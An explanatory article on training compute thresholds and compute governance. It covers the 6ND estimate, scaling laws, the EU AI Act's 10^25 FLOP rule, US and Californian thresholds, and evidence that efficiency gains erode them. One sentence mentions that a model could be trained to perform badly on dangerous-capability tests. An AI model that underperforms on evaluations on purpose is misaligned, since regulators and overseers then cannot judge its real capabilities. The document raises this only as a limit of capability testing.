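# Training compute thresholds and compute governance in AI policy

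## What is training compute, and why would a regulator measure it?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a law or regulation. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a government, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. Both concern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Thresholds are part of compute governance, a wider set of ideas about how governments can use AI chips and data centres to observe, steer or restrict AI development.

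Regulators measure training compute as a proxy for a model's potential to do large-scale harm, which is hard to observe, especially before the model exists. Compute is easier to observe, and developers have to plan and pay for it in advance. How well it indicates danger remains the main dispute in the field.

### Counting operations

A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting its training data. For a language model, that data is text split into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of the arithmetic needed for these adjustments, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the training run.

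This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, show how to convert speed to a total using the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

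Someone with no access to the chips can still estimate the total from two numbers. The standard formula is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four operations more.

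Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. So C is about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure for Meta's training budget. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the American one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), less than a hundredth as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

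The compute count depends on which parameters and stages of training it includes. Many models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N is the number of parameters active on each token, following the convention in *ÜberWeb* (2026). It is harder to decide where training ends. After the main run, called pretraining, developers refine the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The preamble to the EU Act includes this post-training in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The last reason held for the models of 2024, but it will no longer apply if developers come to use a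 large share of their compute after pretraining.

### From compute to loss

The reason to think the total matters at all comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and its training compute. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

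L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. More compute can reduce these two terms, which together make up the reducible loss, but it cannot reduce E.

If a developer always splits its compute budget between N and D to minimize loss, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is C^(−0.154). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, which removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss that remains.

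Those exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had also made the published fit worse. With their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the cut is about 34 percent.

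The difference between 30 and 34 percent hardly matters to a regulator. How much of the loss more compute can reduce matters more. By the corrected fit, Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has a loss of about 1.97, of which only about 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total loss by less than 3 percent. The formula does not predict whether that would improve the model's abilities a little or a lot.

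Nor does compute fix the loss on its own. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times the text. It scored 67.5 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points better than Gopher. Developers also depart from the optimal split on purpose. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. *ÜberWeb* lists one such model, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times Chinchilla's compute, yet the corrected formula gives it a higher reducible loss, about 0.20. (The comparison is rough: 36 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the fit, and the two models learned from different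 text.)

Hoffmann and colleagues ran one set of experiments at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 3,000 times below the EU threshold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately as the target run gets larger relative to the runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) offers a revised law with smaller errors in most of its extrapolation tests. The exact curve is still open to revision, but the finding that loss falls smoothly with compute, with diminishing returns, is among the best supported in the field.

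### From loss to harm

To justify a compute threshold, a regulator must infer loss from compute, capability from loss, and risk from capability. The scaling law supports only the first of these inferences.

Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, but the improvement is uneven. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and accuracy jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. A counterargument is that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a car crashes.

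The link between capability and risk is weaker still. Heim and Koessler argue that a more capable model is probably riskier, both because people can misuse it for worse things and because more people will rely on it. But they also name influences on risk that are unrelated to the model's training: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious actors there are and how able they are, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Because training compute is connected to risk only through three imperfect correlations, they call it "a very crude proxy for risk". Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of the thresholds, agrees that the proxy is crude but disagrees with them about what it is useful for.

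### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

A separate argument starts from the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) begins with the technical ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and compute. Its nineteen contributors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, universities and other institutes. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties of chips that make regulation feasible.

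Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses it needs permits and a large enough power supply. Satellite images can show the building but not what the machines inside are doing, and an owner could hide some of the machines underground.

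Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A company can cut off a customer's access to its chips, but nobody can cut off access to a method once it has been published. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90 percent of the market for contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared.

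Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to set rules on the use of finished models as well as on training, but doubt that rules on use alone can suffice against the gravest risks. A single copy of a trained model runs on modest hardware, so a thief, or anyone who downloads a published model, can run it out of a regulator's sight. Developers still train the most advanced models in a few conspicuous places, which makes training easier to monitor.

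A regulator can count the chips in a data centre, or it can label a model by the number of operations used to train it. A law can label models this way without controlling any chips. The two measurements are useful together because a regulator can tell from a cluster's size whether it could have trained a model above a given threshold, and can use hardware records to confirm what a developer has reported.

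The paper sorts the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement, and gives candidate policies for each. Its authors disagree about which of these policies would be desirable.

Governments could learn who is building advanced models by requiring cloud companies, which rent out much of the world's AI hardware, to verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing and to report large training runs. The regulator would then hold commercial and strategic secrets, which would make it a target for spies.

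Allocation means changing who gets compute, and when. The simplest form is subsidised computing for research with public benefits. The paper's boldest proposal is a "compute reserve", similar to a strategic petroleum reserve, in which a government or group of governments buys most or all of the leading chips at market price and then sells or leases them at a pace it judges safe. In one illustration, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the rest back for at least six months. The paper also lists drawbacks: chips would cost more, those in storage would lose value, and the officials in charge would control the pace of a whole technology.

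Enforcement could work through the same cloud providers. A developer planning a large deployment would have to submit the results of a safety audit before the provider released the capacity, and the provider could withdraw access after a violation. The paper also describes chips that will not run without a valid licence, or that cannot be linked into large clusters, but treats their feasibility as unproven.

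The paper describes both the risks and the limits of governing compute. Monitoring computation can expose private and commercial information. Central control over a resource that most of the economy uses invites capture by powerful companies, and the paper warns that governments could use that control to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring any fixed level of capability within reach of more people each year. Some specialised models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute used for a leading chatbot. Strict controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

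Their answer to falling costs is that the most capable models at any time should still require enormous amounts of compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models, so the developers of those models remain few and visible. This is a large concession, because on this view compute governance mostly affects when a capability spreads and who has it first, and society has to use the delay to prepare defences.

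The safeguards they propose follow from the warnings:

- Leave consumer hardware, small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips alone. Data-centre AI chips were under 1 percent of all high-end chips made in 2022.
- Collect as little information as possible, and develop technology that can confirm compliance without revealing anything else.
- Keep compute controls for harms so large that no one could compensate for them afterwards.
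- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Write limits on the regulator's powers into statute, with judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who ask what a threshold on training compute should do, credit the measure with several practical advantages besides its link to risk. Once a developer has chosen N and D, it can easily calculate 6ND, before renting any chips. Using deliberately low 2024 prices, they estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million, so nobody crosses the threshold by accident and few small firms or universities come near it. Cloud companies can also confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data, because they bill by the chip-hour. Finally, a developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold,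 while using the same algorithms, ends up with a weaker model.

These advantages make compute convenient to measure, but most of them apply equally to a developer's electricity bill, so the argument for measuring compute still depends on its rough correlation with risk. The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do, and the Institute for Law & AI's article describes the problems with this at length. Evaluators can test a model only after the developer has paid to train it, and they have no agreed method. A test can show that a dangerous ability is present but can rarely show that it is absent, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the relevant tests.

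Both works therefore recommend using compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look and to trigger duties that suit a crude measure: telling the government, evaluating the model, and assessing its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions to apply from the start, provided the developer can drop them if testing shows they were unnecessary. They compare compute thresholds to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. The number of users triggers the assessment but does not determine its outcome.

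Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, however. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it is exempt from the tests, and no later step in the process corrects the mistake. Heim and Koessler rely on other rules to catch some of these models. The argument for using compute as a filter is therefore strongest if dangerous general-purpose models are nearly always large, which is an empirical question whose answer may change.

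*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with two other kinds. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Anthropic uses capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties particular abilities to particular protective measures. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm. For example, it might require that a system not raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have long had such limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

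A risk threshold is the right one in principle, since harm is what regulators care about. But estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to settle many decisions, and a company that has to stay under a risk limit has a motive to underestimate its risk. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk and more closely related to it than compute is. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, work out which capabilities would make a model exceed that level, and use those capability thresholds to decide whether to train or release it. In their scheme, the compute threshold is applied first to identify which models to examine, and it is not used to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

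## What do the legal thresholds require, and whom do they cover?

Of the five rules and bills in this table, only the European one and California's second attempt are in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Revoked, January 2025 |
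| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 operations | Rescinded, May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |

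### Executive Order 14110

The US order (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies to file reports, but they did not need permission to train or release anything.

A company training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the training and how it was protecting the run against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the government issued testing guidance, the company had to include any results it had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real events and on the model's ability to copy itself.

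The main threshold was 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both figures were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with technical conditions and keep those up to date.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, were networked at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at its peak, would reach the model threshold in

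10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A cluster at the cluster rule's threshold would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Real training runs get perhaps 40 percent of peak speed, so the cluster would take 29 days to complete a run at the threshold for reporting a model. A cluster half that size would have been exempt from the cluster rule and could still have finished the same run in about two months, although its user would have had to report the model.

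The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training models with more than 10^26 operations on such clusters. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Above this threshold, the burden of proof falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.

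Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run begins, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission means to enforce the Act. The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

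When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception. Useful evidence concerns the model's capabilities, such as benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe because, under its interpretation, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the safeguards help manage. The provider's duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

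The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. Reach is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power is the Act's main protection against small but dangerous models, but it depends on someone noticing them.

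Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Commission uses a lower compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose at all. A system that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

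Systemic risk adds four duties under Article 55, which the Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

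Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the AI Office has assessed as adequate. Those that use another method must explain it and can expect more requests for information.

### What the Commission counts

The guidelines say how to measure the 10^25. A provider can use the formula C ≈ 6ND or work from the hardware:

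C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L their running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the fraction of that peak they achieved. For H100s the guidelines use 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

Developers must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for post-training and for generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of older models, it must also count the compute used to build them.

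The compute count excludes evaluations and red-teaming, failed experiments that contributed only knowledge, the training of separate reward models, and the generation of publicly available synthetic data. The most consequential exclusion applies to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer need not count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a small model can gain some of the abilities of a very large one and remain far below the threshold.

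The provider's estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can start below the threshold and cross it later, even after release, if the provider continues to train it. The provider is expected to keep track of the total training compute.

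A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 itself. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of that threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach these levels and describes the rule as forward-looking. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including notification.

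The one-third rule fits the Commission's reasoning that a large change to a model needs a lot of compute. It is less suited to fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards using little compute. The original provider would have to anticipate such fine-tuning in its risk assessment.

The Act applies wherever the developer is based, and it can apply even without a public release. The Commission considers a model to have been placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

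### Enforcement, and whether the number has moved

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish non-compliance until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures such as recalling a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

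Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without going through the full legislative process. It had not changed the threshold from 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on its website. That text includes the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act that summer.

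A LexisNexis summary (2026) of an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Raising it would ease the burden on developers of mid-range models, but companies also want to know early whether a planned training run will be regulated, and frequent changes to the threshold make that harder.

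### American rules after 2023

Later measures also used the executive order's figure of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans, and the ability to shut a model down, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed export controls on chips and on the weights of some advanced models, and used the same figure to define "controlled models". The Commerce Department rescinded the framework that May.

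Newsom did sign Senate Bill No. 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is one that has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so the law seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's model.

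When they release a new model, all frontier developers must publish a short transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.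 Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

California's law applies to developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with high revenue. A well-funded start-up with a very large model and few sales would have only the lighter duties. In California, companies mostly decide what their safety frameworks contain, whereas EU law requires model evaluations, which the Commission can check by testing the models.

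New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Like California's, they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, a case that the European counting rules largely miss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

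### Who is covered

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at the European and American thresholds. He assumed H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at 2,000 trillion operations per second, 40 percent efficiency and a price of $2 per chip-hour. On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs almost the same as in Heim and Koessler's estimate. Clark then multiplied the cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

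These are historical prices, and they depend on numerical precision. H100s run at about half that speed in the 16-bit format, so the same operations would have cost about twice as much. Since the Commission counts every operation equally, a developer can cross the threshold for less money by using lower precision. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one run but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French firm Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected.

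The Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk. By April 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025) quote those figures in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and forecast their growth. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but outside counts like Epoch's rely on estimates because many developers do not disclose their compute.

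Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI. Training compute in Epoch's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast based on chip production and spending had compute for all AI work growing 3.4-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

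The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run accounted for about 90 percent of the year's total, and the pattern was similar in earlier years. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would use between 5 and 50 percent of each year's total. Their simulation adds models to each size range until that range's share of the compute is used up, then counts the models above each threshold.

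| Models above the threshold by the end of 2028 | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast counts models, and one company may have many. The number of models the law covers could also differ from the forecast. Some models will be available only in China or will not count as general-purpose, which would make the legal total smaller, while companies that modify existing models could make it larger. The database omits models that are not expensive, popular, highly cited or otherwise notable, so Kumar and Manning regard their medians as closer to a lower bound. Their result is also sensitive to the assumption about the largest run, because a few giant models would use compute that could have trained many smaller ones.

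Even at the low end of the range, the EU AI Act will presume that more than a hundred models match the most advanced ones if 10^25 stays in place. Most of them clearly will not, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Article 52 lets a provider rebut the presumption only "exceptionally", but by 2028 providers could have good grounds to try for most of the models above the threshold.

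## How well does training compute track capability and risk?

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models trained below the threshold stay harmless. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Hooker, who then headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, doubts the second condition. She calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". More than two years of relevant evidence has appeared since.

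### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's first evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Among models of up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years.

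These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws' thresholds are measured in operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one: Qwen3-8B used more than five times as much as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The leaderboard is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks. Hooker's explanation for the trend, that developers have learned to get more out of each operation, is still relevant to compute thresholds. They have done this by removing duplicate and low-quality text from the training data and by improving the model's design and its training after pretraining.

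Patel and Han (2026) measured part of this gain in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text dataset. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, a little under a doubling each year.

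Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, defends thresholds while conceding that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. It argues that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. Better data and methods also help whoever has the most chips. On this view, a threshold works if it covers the leading models, even if smaller models later gain the same abilities. The length of that delay matters a great deal because it is all the time a regulator has to prepare.

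### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models across time. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test results and the formula

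score = σ(s(m − d))

Here m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s determines how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

The next step relates capability to training compute, C:

m = k ln C + q

The constant k describes how much capability extra compute buys, and q stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

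e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). A developer could then match a model that had just crossed the American threshold of 10^26 without reaching the European threshold of 10^25.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, mostly because the three Llama generations give different values of k.

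| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Llama 1 | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Average of all three | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Their central estimate was ninefold a year when they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models.

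They also assumed that algorithms improve equally at every scale, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. This could partly explain why Patel and Han found a slower rate at 10^19 FLOP, although they also looked only at public methods and pretraining. Ho and colleagues' figure could also be wrong in the other direction, because they left out distilled models. A company that can learn from a rival's outputs may catch up faster than the figure implies.

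The same data partly support the defenders of compute thresholds. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. Much of the rest presumably came from larger training runs, so the companies with the most compute still had an advantage. But even by a slow estimate in the table, a threshold set at the frontier falls well behind it within a few years, and lawmakers have not changed the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold since choosing it.

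### Capability from reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Hooker's essay came out shortly before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

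Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show that little of this gain came from pretraining. The scores below are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
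| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can only be compared between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored well below o3.

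The Californian and European rules count the operations used in reinforcement learning, though Heim and Koessler would not. But even a full count doesn't reflect that some kinds of training improve a model more per operation than others. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training needed for a model to make use of longer reasoning can take very little compute relative to the improvement it brings. Two models with the same total training compute may therefore differ greatly in ability.

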